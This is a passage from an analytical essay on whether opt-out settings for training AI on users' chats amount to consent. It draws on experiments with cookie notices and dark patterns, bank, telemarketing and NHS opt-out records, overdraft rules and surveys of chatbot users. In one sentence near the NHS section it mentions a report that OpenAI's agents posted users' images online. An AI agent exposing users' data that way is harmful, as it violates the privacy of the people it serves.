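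Under opt-out, an AI company knows what share of its users have switched training off ($y$), but it never observes what share would have agreed under opt-in ($x$). If 10% of users refuse, the opt-out rate is the same whether all of the other 90% would have agreed under opt-in or almost none would have.

The company could find out by showing randomly chosen new users the same question with the opposite answer preset. Cursor already runs live comparisons of different models on its users, and this test would need only a second version of the sign-up screen. If $x$ and $y$ added up to nearly 1, the company would have good evidence that the setting reflects what people want. If the sum were well below 1, the company could estimate how many of the people whose chats it trains on had never made a choice.

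## Experiments on the wording and layout of consent requests

Besides changing the preset answer, a company testing its sign-up screen can move the question somewhere more visible, rename the switch or explain what training involves. Researchers have tested such changes for years, mostly on cookie notices and more recently on requests to train AI. If a better screen brings people's answers closer to what they want, those answers could be better evidence of consent.

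### Whether people notice the question

In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues report three experiments on the cookie notice of a German e-commerce site. Between November 2018 and March 2019, they showed different versions to 82,890 visitors and logged what each visitor did. They did not first ask visitors for permission to include them in the study, because they expected most to ignore the request.

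The first experiment showed visitors the same notice in one of six positions. When it was a box in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors clicked on it. Websites most often use thin bars, but only 9.6% clicked on a thin bar along the bottom of the screen and 2.9% on one along the top. Most visitors left the site within ten seconds, so many would have ignored any notice, but this was equally true for every position.

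Under Simmons's conditions, silence counts as consent only if the person knows that someone is asking for it. Of the 49 non-clickers who answered a follow-up survey, 20 said they had not seen the notice. Only 110 people took the survey, and people who answer surveys probably notice more than most, so the true share of non-clickers who missed the notice may be higher.

In the second experiment, some notices listed the purposes of the cookies or the companies behind them, each with a tick box. About 30% of visitors on mobile devices and 10% on computers accepted everything when every box was already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty. Utz and colleagues checked this against three million records, covering 2,000 websites, from Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie notices. In those records, 98.8% of people who submitted an answer accepted everything if the boxes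 started ticked, compared with 5.6% if they started empty.

This gap is much wider than the 27-point average found in default experiments, and the survey suggests why. Of the 61 respondents who had clicked on a notice, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them, and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. Many people seem to have pressed whatever button removed the notice, so the way the boxes were set determined whether they consented. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, which had a preset toggle, worked similarly.

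When Utz and colleagues asked what "Decline" would do, 28 of 94 people wrongly expected to lose access to the website. Users of an assistant could easily make the same mistake about a training toggle, and one sentence saying that the service works whether the toggle is on or off would correct it.

### Designs that steer people

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested how well such designs work. Strahilevitz (2022) described the set-up in a presentation of the same name for California's privacy regulator. The participants were a large sample of American adults, weighted to match the census. They spent the first ten minutes of a survey giving information about themselves, and the researchers then offered them a service that protects personal data and monitors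 credit history, for $8.99 a month after a free trial. Participants believed their own money was at stake, though nobody charged them.

In one experiment, the control group could simply accept or decline a service. deceptive.design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined* reproduces the screens shown to a second group, which saw a mild dark pattern. This group could choose "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options". Anyone who picked "Other options" then had to choose between a sentence accepting the service and "I do not want to protect my data or credit history".

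People who saw the mild version were more than twice as likely to sign up as the control group, and those who saw a more aggressive version were nearly four times as likely. According to the University of Chicago Law School, where Strahilevitz teaches, the mild version also provoked less anger. An AI company that steers its users gently can therefore expect few complaints, so it should not treat a lack of complaints as a sign that users agreed.

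The mild version combined a recommendation, an extra step and a refusal worded to sound foolish, so the experiment shows that the combination works but not how much the wording contributed.

### Feeling in control

People also misjudge how much choice a screen gives them. Paul Graßl and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands measured this in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, first published in 2021. They told British participants that the study was about the visual design of eight news websites. Each site opened with a cookie request, and the researchers varied whether one answer was preselected, whether it was in colour, and whether the other answer was hidden behind a "Manage options" button.

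In the first experiment, with 228 people, all three features favoured agreeing. Participants agreed to 93.8% of the requests, and only 4% of people gave different answers on different sites, so the features had no detectable effect. Most people agreed even when the request had none of the features. Graßl and colleagues suspect that years of cookie banners have taught people to agree automatically.

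In the second experiment, with 255 people, the features favoured refusing. Agreement fell to 53.2%, and 36.1% of participants changed their answers between sites. Hiding "Agree" behind the extra button multiplied the odds of refusing by about 2.5, while colour again made no difference. Participants misremembered 15.3% of the answers they had given earlier in the session, compared with 2.6% in the first experiment, where nearly everyone had given the same answer every time.

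Afterwards the researchers showed participants screenshots of the requests and asked how much control each one gave them over their data. The average ratings were low, 32 and 40 out of 100. In both experiments people reported slightly more control when one option was hidden, even in the first, where the hidden option was refusal. Graßl and colleagues think the words "Manage options" may have given that impression.

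The effect was small, and participants rated the requests some time after answering them, on a slider that started at zero. Still, the effect appeared twice, and it fits the warning in *Gone in 15 Seconds* (Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte, 2013) that control can ease people's concerns and so lead them to take more risks with their data. If an AI company's users say in a survey that they feel in control of their data, that is weak evidence that they know whether the training switch is on.

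### Plainer words and fuller explanations

In their third experiment, Utz and colleagues told some of 32,225 visitors that the website "uses cookies" and others that it "collects your data". Slightly more people responded to the notice that mentioned cookies. Including a link to the privacy policy made no significant difference.

The test is weak evidence that wording hardly matters, because all the boxes started empty and almost nobody ticked one under either wording. Plainer words therefore had almost no agreement to reduce. The test also didn't measure whether "collects your data" would lead people to untick a box that started ticked, which is the relevant question for an opt-out.

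Adjerid and colleagues (2013) found that the effect of a privacy notice depends on what people compare it with. In their first experiment, people's willingness to disclose information depended on how good the protection looked by comparison, even when the actual risk stayed the same. This matters when a company changes its terms. For example, a programmer who remembers that GitHub used to promise not to train on her data may react more strongly to the new terms than a newcomer who reads the same text.

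In the second experiment, small distractions that left the risk unchanged, such as a short delay, weakened the effect of the notice. The tenant closed her notice months before she wrote to her landlord. If a short delay can weaken a notice's effect, a notice at sign-up probably has little influence on what she types about her son's asthma. A reminder in the chat window would reach her at a more useful moment.

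People also respond to how precisely a risk is described. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, conclude that uncertainty about the likelihood of a data leak drives people away from personalised AI, beyond the effect of any general preference for privacy. Publishing error rates for the filters that remove personal details from chats would make AI companies' notices more honest and might reassure some users.

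Explaining the technology seems to have less effect. In *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025) described an imaginary sleep app to 240 people. Each participant was told that the data would be analysed by a human expert, an AI with traceable reasoning, or an AI nobody could fully interpret. All three groups were about equally willing to share health data. But the explanations covered how the app reached its advice, not what would later happen to the data, so they resemble a training notice only loosely.

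In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better format helps people understand what they are accepting. They asked 293 parents of young children to imagine deciding whether their child could use a learning website. Each parent read the site's privacy policy in one of six formats, then answered six questions without looking back. Parents needed five correct answers to pass.

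Slides that each stayed on screen for at least five seconds worked best, and 41.7% of the parents who saw them passed at the first attempt. The pass rate was 30.6% for a version that split the policy into six highlighted pages with the same minimum time. Of the parents who failed and tried again after a second reading, 64.9% improved. Even with the best format, most people missed at least two of six points that the designers had deliberately emphasised. A notice about training has far fewer points to convey, so a company might do better with one sentence and one question.

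Three of the formats let parents consent whatever their score, and 97.3% of those who failed the test consented. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that such screens can record agreement without understanding. The figure probably overstates the problem, because these parents saw the correct answers before they decided, and some may have understood the terms by the time they accepted them. They were also playing a role, with no real child's data at stake. Still, when nearly everyone who fails a test clicks "agree", the click alone is almost no evidence of what a person understood.

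### Asking people to train an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool studied consent to AI training more directly, using the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer costs money.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports that people who believed their choices in a game would train an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when it cost them money. The researchers think these participants were trying to teach the AI to be fair. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

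This lets researchers see whether people have understood a notice, since those who realize they are training an AI should play differently. In *Opting In* (2026), the same team let some participants choose whether to contribute to training and whether to read how the AI would use their choices. Most opted in, and most did not read the explanation. Those who opted in without reading it played like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

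Agreeing to training, then, had no visible effect on most participants' behaviour. They may have understood the request and not cared, which would still count as consent on most accounts, or they may have clicked past it. The difference between readers and non-readers may have another cause, since participants chose whether to read and people who care about fairness may be more curious about what an AI will learn from them.

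A second experiment compared brief and detailed explanations. Both led to similar reading times and similar changes in play, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix consent by shortening the notice.

### A chatbot for Swiss voters

The experiment closest to the tenant's situation asked people to share real conversations with an assistant. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming Swiss ballots. After at least two exchanges, participants decided whether to donate their anonymised chats to train an open-source model, with no answer preset.

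All participants read a short description of how the project would use the data. Some also saw a label, styled like those on food packaging, that set out where the model came from and how the project protected privacy. Others got a control panel with four questions about how much of the chat to share, for what purposes, on whose servers and for how long.

| What participants saw | People | Donated |
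|---|---|---|
| Short description only | 50 | 90.0% |
| Description and label | 53 | 90.6% |
| Description and control panel | 45 | 93.3% |
| Description, label and control panel | 57 | 93.0% |

Overall, 91.7% of the 205 participants donated, and neither the label nor the panel made a detectable difference. This is a ceiling effect, since so few people refused that the rate had little room to rise. If the panel had halved refusals, the rate would have risen from about 90% to 95%, and a study of this size would often miss a change that small.

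Wildemann and Ambach also ran a Bayesian analysis and concluded that the treatments had no effect. The analysis compared no difference with a difference of any size, including large ones, so it gives good evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence against a small one. The researchers also checked whether the label informed people, and those who saw it did not feel noticeably better informed than those who did not. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a notice did teach people something new.

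The ceiling makes it hard to detect an increase in donations, but not a large decrease. If the panel had made many people think twice and cut donations to 75%, the drop would have been clear. This should somewhat reassure companies that worry detailed choices will frighten users away.

Of the 102 participants who used the panel, 73.5% were willing to share whole conversations, but 67.6% allowed only academic research and 59.8% wanted the project to delete the data once the research had served its purpose. So about two-thirds ruled out commercial use, which is what an AI company would be asking for. The people who saw only a yes-or-no question donated at nearly the same rate but had no way to express such limits, and neither do users who are given a single training switch.

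Several features of the study probably pushed the donation rate up. Wildemann and Ambach presented it as an academic project in support of Swiss democracy, which made refusing awkward. They recruited about half the participants through LinkedIn, universities and personal contacts, although the paid panel members donated just as often. Another 79 people started the survey but did not finish it, and some may have left rather than refuse. The donation was also simulated. The researchers stored no chats but told participants this only at the end, so the participants' choices were sincere but had no consequences.

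### Phrases such as "help improve the model"

None of these experiments varied the phrase that AI companies favour. Wildemann and Ambach used a similar one, "To help improve its quality, we invite you to donate", but every participant received the same request. When they asked what had mattered most, improving the AI or the chatbot was the most common theme, in 21.7% of 120 answers. This may show that the appeal works, or that people asked for a reason repeat the one they have just read.

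The other evidence is indirect and mixed. Changing "cookies" to "your data" had little effect on the German site, but in the survey-invitation experiments it made a large difference whether the box was labeled "Notify me" or "Do NOT notify me". Those two labels reverse what ticking the box does, though, while "Improve the model for everyone" and "Train on my conversations" would describe the same switch in the same position.

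A company could compare a friendly label with a plain one by randomly assigning new users to see one or the other, with no answer preselected so that the consent rate could rise or fall. A day later, it could ask both groups what they had allowed. If far more people refused under the plain label, the difference in refusal rates would estimate the share of users who agree under the friendly label to something they would otherwise refuse.

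The company might object that "Train on my conversations" sounds more alarming than the practice deserves, so some of the extra refusals would also come from misunderstanding. The follow-up question would show which label left more people with an accurate idea of what happens to their chats.

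## What happened under earlier opt-out systems

The experiments measured what people do within a few minutes when asked directly, while records from real opt-out systems show how many people refuse over several years. The rates vary widely. In the United States, perhaps one bank customer in twenty refused to let banks share personal data, while households registered more than a third of the country's home phone numbers on a list that telemarketers may not call.

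### Bank privacy notices

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 governs how American financial companies share customers' data. Under the rules in the Federal Register's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information* (2000), a bank must send customers a notice of its privacy practices. It must also give them a chance to opt out before it shares their non-public information with unaffiliated companies. According to *Privacy Notices*, from Wisconsin's consumer agency DATCP, the company is free to share a customer's information if she has not opted out about 30 days after the mailing. She can still opt out later, but nobody can retrieve what the company has already shared. GitHub's terms for Copilot users work in much the same way.

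Few customers opted out. *Get Noticed*, which the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse sent as comments to the US Federal Trade Commission, cites news reports of an opt-out rate of 5% or less.

People disagreed about why so few customers opted out. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, cited "apparent apathy" in *Bank privacy notices cost consumers over 700m annually* (2012) and argued that the mailings only raised costs. The securities industry thought customers were satisfied. BenefitsPRO's *Consumers satisfied with privacy disclosures SIA finds* (2001) describes an industry poll of 1,001 adults in which 73% approved of the opt-out policy. Of those who remembered getting a notice, 67% said they had read it, and 84% of those readers said they understood it. But the figures on reading and understanding leave out everyone who did not remember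 a notice, and a person can approve of having a right to refuse without approving of the sharing.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse blamed ignorance, because few of the people who contacted the group had noticed or read their notices, and those who had were confused about the basics. People who contact a privacy group probably care about privacy more than most, so the general public may have been even less aware of the notices.

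The rate alone cannot settle the argument, because it does not reveal how many customers saw a notice.

The previous experiments rarely asked people why they kept a default, but one survey of employees did. *When Nudges Fail* (2013), by the law professor Lauren Willis, reports that among employees who had stayed with the default in their pension plan, 37.9% said they had never got round to choosing, 28.4% lacked information, 20% thought their employer had endorsed the default, and 19% did not know they could change it. Employees could give more than one reason. A pension matters more to most people than a bank's data sharing, so ignorance is probably a more common reason for not responding to bank notices than for keeping a pension default.

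### The Do Not Call registry

Before 2003, Americans could refuse telemarketing calls only one company at a time, unless their state kept a do-not-call list. Each telemarketer had to record the people who had told it to stop. *Implementation of the National Do-Not-Call Registry* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the FTC decided this system was ineffective and too burdensome for consumers, and so created a single national registry. People could register by calling once from the phone they wanted listed, or by filling in a web form and replying to an email within 72 hours.

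According to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025), people added more than 10 million numbers to the National Do Not Call Registry in its first four days, nearly 52 million in three months, and 62 million within a year. *A Call To End Them All*, from destinationCRM, reports that there were 166 million residential phone numbers at the time, so the first-year total was about 37% of them. About 17% of the 62 million came from existing state lists, so new registrations covered a little under a third of residential numbers.

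Estimates for later years differ. BetaNews' *3 out of 4 Registered for Do-Not-Call* (2006) describes a poll in which 76% of adults said they had registered, up from 57% two years earlier. Farbman (2005), writing for a survey company, estimated that 45% of landline numbers were registered. Some people in the poll may have wrongly believed they had registered. The current total of 259 million registered numbers is a poor measure of how many people object, since one person can register several numbers, as the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) notes.

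Part of the reason more people used this registry than the bank opt-outs must be that they minded sales calls more. A sales call interrupts dinner, whereas most customers never see any effect of a bank's data sharing. But the old company-by-company lists covered the same calls, and they did not meet the demand that became clear within days of the registry's opening. Low use of a laborious opt-out is therefore poor evidence that people are content.

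The registry also had two advantages over bank notices. Every unwanted call reminded people that they had something to refuse, and people could tell that refusing worked. The FTC reports that in one survey, people on the registry received 6 telemarketing calls a month, compared with 22 for other people, and 92% of respondents had heard of the registry. GAO was unsure how representative the surveys were, but people would easily notice a difference that large.

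Bank customers still have to opt out separately with each institution. The American consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2024), repeats this criticism in a report on state privacy laws. Training settings resemble the bank notices. If the tenant uses three assistants, she has to find three settings. Nothing alerts her when a company trains on her letter, and she sees no change when she opts out.

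Even the registry did not reach everyone equally. *Who Signed Up for the Do-Not-Call List?* matched registered numbers to local population data and found more sign-ups in areas with higher incomes and more education, and fewer in areas where many people were linguistically isolated. Since registering was free and took minutes, people in areas with fewer sign-ups may have been less likely to hear about the registry or understand the offer.

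### Health records in England

Patients of the National Health Service (NHS) in England can stop the use of their confidential records for research and planning. The NHS introduced a single national opt-out in May 2018, after public distrust ended care.data, a planned national database. Patients can opt out through the NHS app or by phone, email or post. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* says the choice stays on record, even after death, unless the patient changes it.

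In May 2021 the government announced another central database, this time of family doctors' records with patients' identities disguised. Campaigners urged people to opt out before a deadline in June. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1.34 million new opt-outs in a month, about four-fifths of the number already on record. The share of the population that had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%. It reached 5.39% by November 2021 and has hardly changed since, with NHS England reporting 5.40% three years later.

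The opt-out had been available for three years, and the new plan gave people a reason to use it and a deadline. So the 2.77% opt-out rate in May 2021 did not measure how many people would object once they heard what was happening. The present rate has the same weakness, because it mostly reflects who was paying attention in one month of 2021.

Opting out was most common among people in their thirties, at 6.37%, and more common among women than men. The rate ranged from 2.31% of patients in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. Tazare and colleagues found no clear link between opting out and deprivation, so the pattern among telephone subscribers does not hold everywhere.

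Many patients are wrong about whether they have opted out. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* describes a survey of 1,279 British adults in May 2026, in which 36% did not know they could opt out and another 21% were unsure. 27% thought they had already opted out, but the official rate was 5.62%. If the sample is typical, about four in five people who believe they opted out have no opt-out on record. The survey covered the whole UK while the official rate covered only England, and some respondents may have been thinking of another health-data choice, but neither explains a gap that wide.

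Willis describes a similar result from a small study in which researchers watched well-educated internet users who worried about privacy try to opt out of online tracking. None managed to opt out as fully as they wanted, though most thought they had succeeded. An opt-out system records such people as willing.

Trust also affects whether people opt out. In 2026 the NHS was using software from Palantir, an American data company, for its Federated Data Platform, which brings together health service data. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out...* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a letter in which the minister, James Frith, wrote that opt-outs had risen by about 60,000 in four months and expressed concern about mistrust of the company. That rise is only about 0.1% of the population. Frith also wrote that the opt-out rate before the 2021 scheme had been below 1%,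 which does not match the 2.77% that Tazare and colleagues calculated from NHS data.

Patients who opted out because of Palantir were using the only opt-out they had, but the national opt-out did not apply to Palantir's NHS data platform. Another minister had told Parliament this in April, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). By September, 44,000 people had filed legal objections to the platform itself, as Stanciuc reports in *Palantir NHS data platform*.

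Opt-outs on this scale do little harm to research just by shrinking the sample. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of 10 million adults with an 80% chance of detecting a change in the rate of a rare cancer. If 5% of people opt out at random, the chance falls to 78%, and if 20% do, it falls to 71%. They worry more that the people who leave may differ from those who stay, which can create false links between illnesses. An AI company would likewise lose little text if one user in twenty refused, though it might lose a larger share of some kinds of conversation, such as those of lawyers or doctors.

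Judging by these earlier systems, an opt-out rate of a few per cent for an AI assistant would be unsurprising whether users approved of training or had never heard of it. To find out which was true, a company could look at how the rate changes when the issue gets more attention, for example after the report that OpenAI's agents had posted users' images online. If opt-outs jumped and then stayed high, as they did in England, many of the people who had not opted out earlier had not been thinking about the question.

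### Refusals set by somebody else

Some opt-outs come from software vendors' default settings. *Who sets the consent signal*, a study of website opt-outs from AI training, covered 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026. The share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Vendors' defaults produced 15% to 78% of these opt-outs, depending on the country.

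The same kind of opt-out is common or rare depending on who has to switch it on. When a vendor does it, 60% to 95% of its sites carry the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% when site owners must do it themselves. In the same study, archived copies of 25 shops built with the Czech e-commerce system Shoptet show the opt-out line appearing on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, too close together for the owners to have decided separately.

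Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. They are more likely to have staff who know about the option, as are businesses that buy an AI assistant. But their owners may also have more valuable content to protect, and the study did not include a survey of what owners wanted.

An AI developer might reasonably object that a shopkeeper who never opened the settings has not refused anything. By the same reasoning, the tenant who never opened hers has not agreed to anything, so a developer that wants to ignore vendors' default refusals can hardly rely on its own default permissions.

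### How banks talked customers out of a protective default

Requiring people to opt in does not always protect them either. Willis's main example is overdraft fees. American banks used to let customers overspend with a debit card and then charge them a median fee of $27 on a median overdraft of about $20. That is equivalent to an annual interest rate above 7,000% if the customer repaid within a week. From 2010, a Federal Reserve rule required banks to get customers' agreement before charging these fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments.

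The rule included safeguards against evasion. Customers had to take some positive step to agree, and banks had to describe the fees in a notice that contained nothing else. Banks also had to give the same account terms to people who refused, and to send those who agreed a confirmation that they could change their minds.

Willis gathered figures on how many customers agreed anyway. Most come from a government study of large banks, and the last comes from community banks' own reports.

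| Customers | Agreed to the fees |
|---|---|
| All accounts at the large banks studied, end of 2010 | 15% |
| Customers with 4 to 10 overdrafts in the first half of 2010 | 35% |
| Customers with more than 10 | 45% |
| Customers with more than 10, at the banks where most people agreed | 66% |
| New accounts at some large banks, 2012 | Over 50% |
| All accounts at community banks offering overdrafts | 60% |

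The overdraft rule was especially meant to protect the customers who overdrew most often, and they were the most likely to give up its protection. Yet in a 2012 poll, more than 75% of people who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee.

Banks got these results largely within the rules. They mailed customers cards that needed only a tick, put an "agree" button on cash machines, stationed staff beside the machines and phoned frequent overdrafters at home. Some blocked online banking until the customer clicked yes or no. New customers had to tick one box or the other, so agreeing took no more effort than refusing. On the law blog Credit Slips, Willis wrote that banks had even made keeping the default more burdensome than leaving it.

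Willis probably overstates the failure. At the end of 2010, 85% of accounts at the large banks still had the protection, as did more than half of the heaviest overdrafters. Sarin (2018) writes in *The Salience Theory of Consumer Financial Regulation* that the new default limited banks' overdraft revenue. Willis cites an estimate that revenue fell by less than 15%, but that figure includes fees on cheques, which the rule did not cover.

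In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) suggest that when a choice is hard to understand, people may leave such defaults without the information they would need to judge them. Complexity can therefore make people less likely to keep a default as well as more likely.

According to Willis, protective defaults fail when a motivated company opposes them, the company can reach the customer, the choice is confusing and people are unsure what they want. All four conditions are likely to hold for AI training. AI companies want the data, they can ask for it in the chat window at any moment, their rules are spread across several documents, and few users have firm views about model weights. If the law required opt-in, a company could ask for consent every week, or just after a good answer.

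The overdraft rule's requirement of equal terms for people who refuse would be useful here. Google's present Gemini setting would not meet it, because a user who refuses training also loses her saved history. Limits on how often a company may ask would also help. The overdraft rule had none, and someone writing a letter who has refused five times may agree the sixth time just to get back to it.

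## What users know, expect and accept

Records from real opt-out systems rarely show how many people knew they had a choice, but researchers can ask users of AI assistants what they know about training and how they feel about it.

### Who knows about the switch

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. They identified these users in June and July 2024 by screening 3,270 people who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. When asked whether the chatbot's parent company uses people's inputs to build a new version that gives better responses, 35.8% said yes, 10.5% said no and 53.8% did not know. When asked whether users could opt out of this, 14.1% said yes and 76.5% did not know.

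Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, found much higher awareness of training among 211 British people who used an assistant at least monthly. When asked whether they had heard of a company using people's chat histories to train and improve its AI models, 75.8% said they had. But only 28.9% knew they could opt out, and 7.1%, or 15 people, had done so.

The two surveys' results on training probably differ so much because their questions differed. Malki and colleagues' participants had read a short definition of training at the start of the survey and only had to recognise a description. Grosse and Ebert's participants had to say what their own chatbot's company does, and could answer "I don't know". Grosse and Ebert's question comes closer to testing the knowledge that consent requires. Malki and colleagues also suspect that many of their participants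 took "training" to mean general improvements to an app.

The American evidence is newer. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* polled 1,944 American adults in June 2026 and found that 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo offers a rival chat service that it advertises as private, so it benefits from alarming results. Its sample also included people who don't use AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, and about half said they never use a chatbot.

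Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Of those shown a description of a training opt-out, 14% had used one in such conversations, compared with 46% of those shown a description of a button for deleting a conversation.

| Survey | Respondents | Knew about training | Knew they could opt out | Had opted out |
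|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | 906 weekly users, UK | 35.8% | 14.1% | Not asked |
| Malki and colleagues | 211 monthly users, UK | 75.8% | 28.9% | 7.1% |
| DuckDuckGo | 1,944 adults, US, including non-users | 47% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kwesi and colleagues | 354 users seeking emotional support, US | Not reported | Not reported | 14% of those shown the control |

These figures give a rough upper limit on how many users could have agreed by staying silent. In Malki and colleagues' sample, 61 people knew about the opt-out and 15 had used it, which leaves 46 who knew and did nothing. Another 150 did not know they could opt out. Even if all 46 meant to agree, they make up only 23% of the 196 people who had not opted out. (The paper elsewhere gives 41 instead of 46, which would make the share 21%.) In Grosse and Ebert's sample, the share cannot be higher than 14.1%.

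Both British surveys took place before Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, and most participants used ChatGPT. A survey of Claude users today might find more people who remember being asked about training.

People may also overstate what they have read. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 23.7% said they had read an assistant's privacy policy, but the paper cites a British study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked on such policies. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 American chatbot users, recruited partly through social media and personal contacts. It asked how far they agreed with the statement "I review the privacy policy or terms of service", and found that they seldom did.

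### What people think the switch does

Users can know about the switch without understanding what it does. Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock settings screen and asked what would happen if they turned training off. Just over half (54%) correctly chose the answer that the company would stop training on their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their data. When asked about deleting their chats, 43% expected the model to lose what it had learned from them, either immediately or within days.

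These mistakes matter for Simmons's condition that a person must be able to tell when it is too late to object. Someone who believes she can erase her past contribution at any time has little reason to decide now. She may leave the switch on for a year, planning to turn it off if she ever writes something private, without realising that a model may already have learned from that year's chats.

Kwesi and colleagues tested how people react when they learn that the switch exists. They described four of nine privacy controls to each participant and asked them to imagine a new chatbot that offered each one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot and how protected they would feel, compared with not having it.

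Participants rated the training opt-out lowest for how protected it made them feel, with the odds of a higher rating about a quarter of those for a button that deletes a conversation. Many had not considered that a company might train on their chats until they read about the opt-out. Others did not understand it, including one who was unsure whether training affected "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Twenty-four participants objected to giving away their emotional disclosures for the company's profit.

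Kwesi and colleagues compared the controls with the delete button, so their statistical result does not establish that an opt-out makes people feel less safe than having no control at all. The written answers do suggest that some people were troubled to learn from the opt-out that their conversations could be used for training. A company therefore has a commercial reason to keep the opt-out inconspicuous, and users who have never noticed it may feel more at ease than they would if they knew about the training.

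### Thirty scenarios about sharing chats

Users who know about a practice may still find it acceptable. To learn what makes a use of chats acceptable, Tran and colleagues paid 300 American ChatGPT users $4 each to complete an online survey built around the theory of contextual integrity. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. A computer filled in seven details at random:

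- the recipient, such as a big tech company, a hospital, an insurer or a government agency
- the recipient's location, in the United States, the European Union or China
- the purpose, such as training future AI models, personalising advertising or fighting terrorism
- the conversations, either all of them or only those on one subject, such as health
- consent, where the user was asked beforehand, was informed, or was not informed
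- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether they still contained personally identifying information

Participants rated how far they agreed that each use was appropriate and that it would concern them, from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The design allows 10,080 different scenarios, more than the 9,000 the participants rated, so Tran and colleagues estimated the effect of each detail across all of them instead of comparing whole scenarios. Their model treats a rating as a sum:

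$$\text{rating} = \text{baseline} + \text{effects of the seven details} + \text{the participant's own tendency} + \text{error}$$

In the baseline scenario, an American hospital receives all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI. The user was asked for consent beforehand, and the conversations contain no identifying information. The table gives the estimated ratings for this scenario and how much they change when one detail is different.

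| Scenario | Appropriate | Concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.38 | 62.36 |
| User informed, but not asked | −0.37 | +0.23 |
| User not informed | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.36 | +1.12 |
| Identifying information left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Recipient is a big tech company | +1.28 | +0.18 |
| Purpose is training future AI models | −0.38 | +0.54 |

People rated a use about four points less appropriate when they were told nothing than when they were asked first. Ratings did not detectably differ between informing people and asking them. The paper prints a t-value of −5.42 for the effect of informing people, which would be highly significant, but this is evidently an error. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives about −0.5, which agrees with the printed p-value of 0.60. The true difference between informing and asking is probably less than two points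 either way.

The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect on either rating. Participants were about as comfortable with a big tech company or an insurer receiving the data as with a hospital, and about as comfortable with its use for training AI models as for improving the user's experience. The margin of error on the training estimate is a little over two points, so training could have a small effect, but probably not one as large as the effect of telling people nothing.

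These findings partly support both sides of the argument about opt-out. A company can argue that users do not object to training in particular, and that they care about being told more than being asked for permission. On these figures, an honest notice is almost as good as a request for consent.

Asking users first made the sharing less objectionable, but they did not find it acceptable even under the best conditions. The baseline rating of 41 is below neutral. The estimate falls to about 34 when the user knows nothing about the sharing and the conversations are neither anonymous nor free of identifying information, so all the safeguards together add less than eight points.

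The wording of the scenarios also weakens the company's argument. "Asked for consent" leaves open whether the person agreed, and someone who imagined refusing would be unlikely to approve of the sharing. "Informed" leaves open whether the person could object, so neither version describes an opt-out exactly. More importantly, the informed user in the scenario knows what happened, while the tenant who missed the notice is closer to the user who was told nothing, whatever the company posted on its website. If most users are unaware of training, as Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests, the company cannot count on the better rating.

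Another possibility is that participants did not read closely. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues made people spend at least five seconds on each scenario, but they dropped the rule because it made the survey too long and annoyed people. Many participants had presumably been spending less time than that. The researchers later discarded anyone who finished the whole survey in under nine minutes, but any remaining hasty reading would still shrink every effect towards zero. The three details that did matter were in the last three sentences of each scenario, where skimming readers may have been more likely to notice them, while the recipient and the purpose were in the first sentence.

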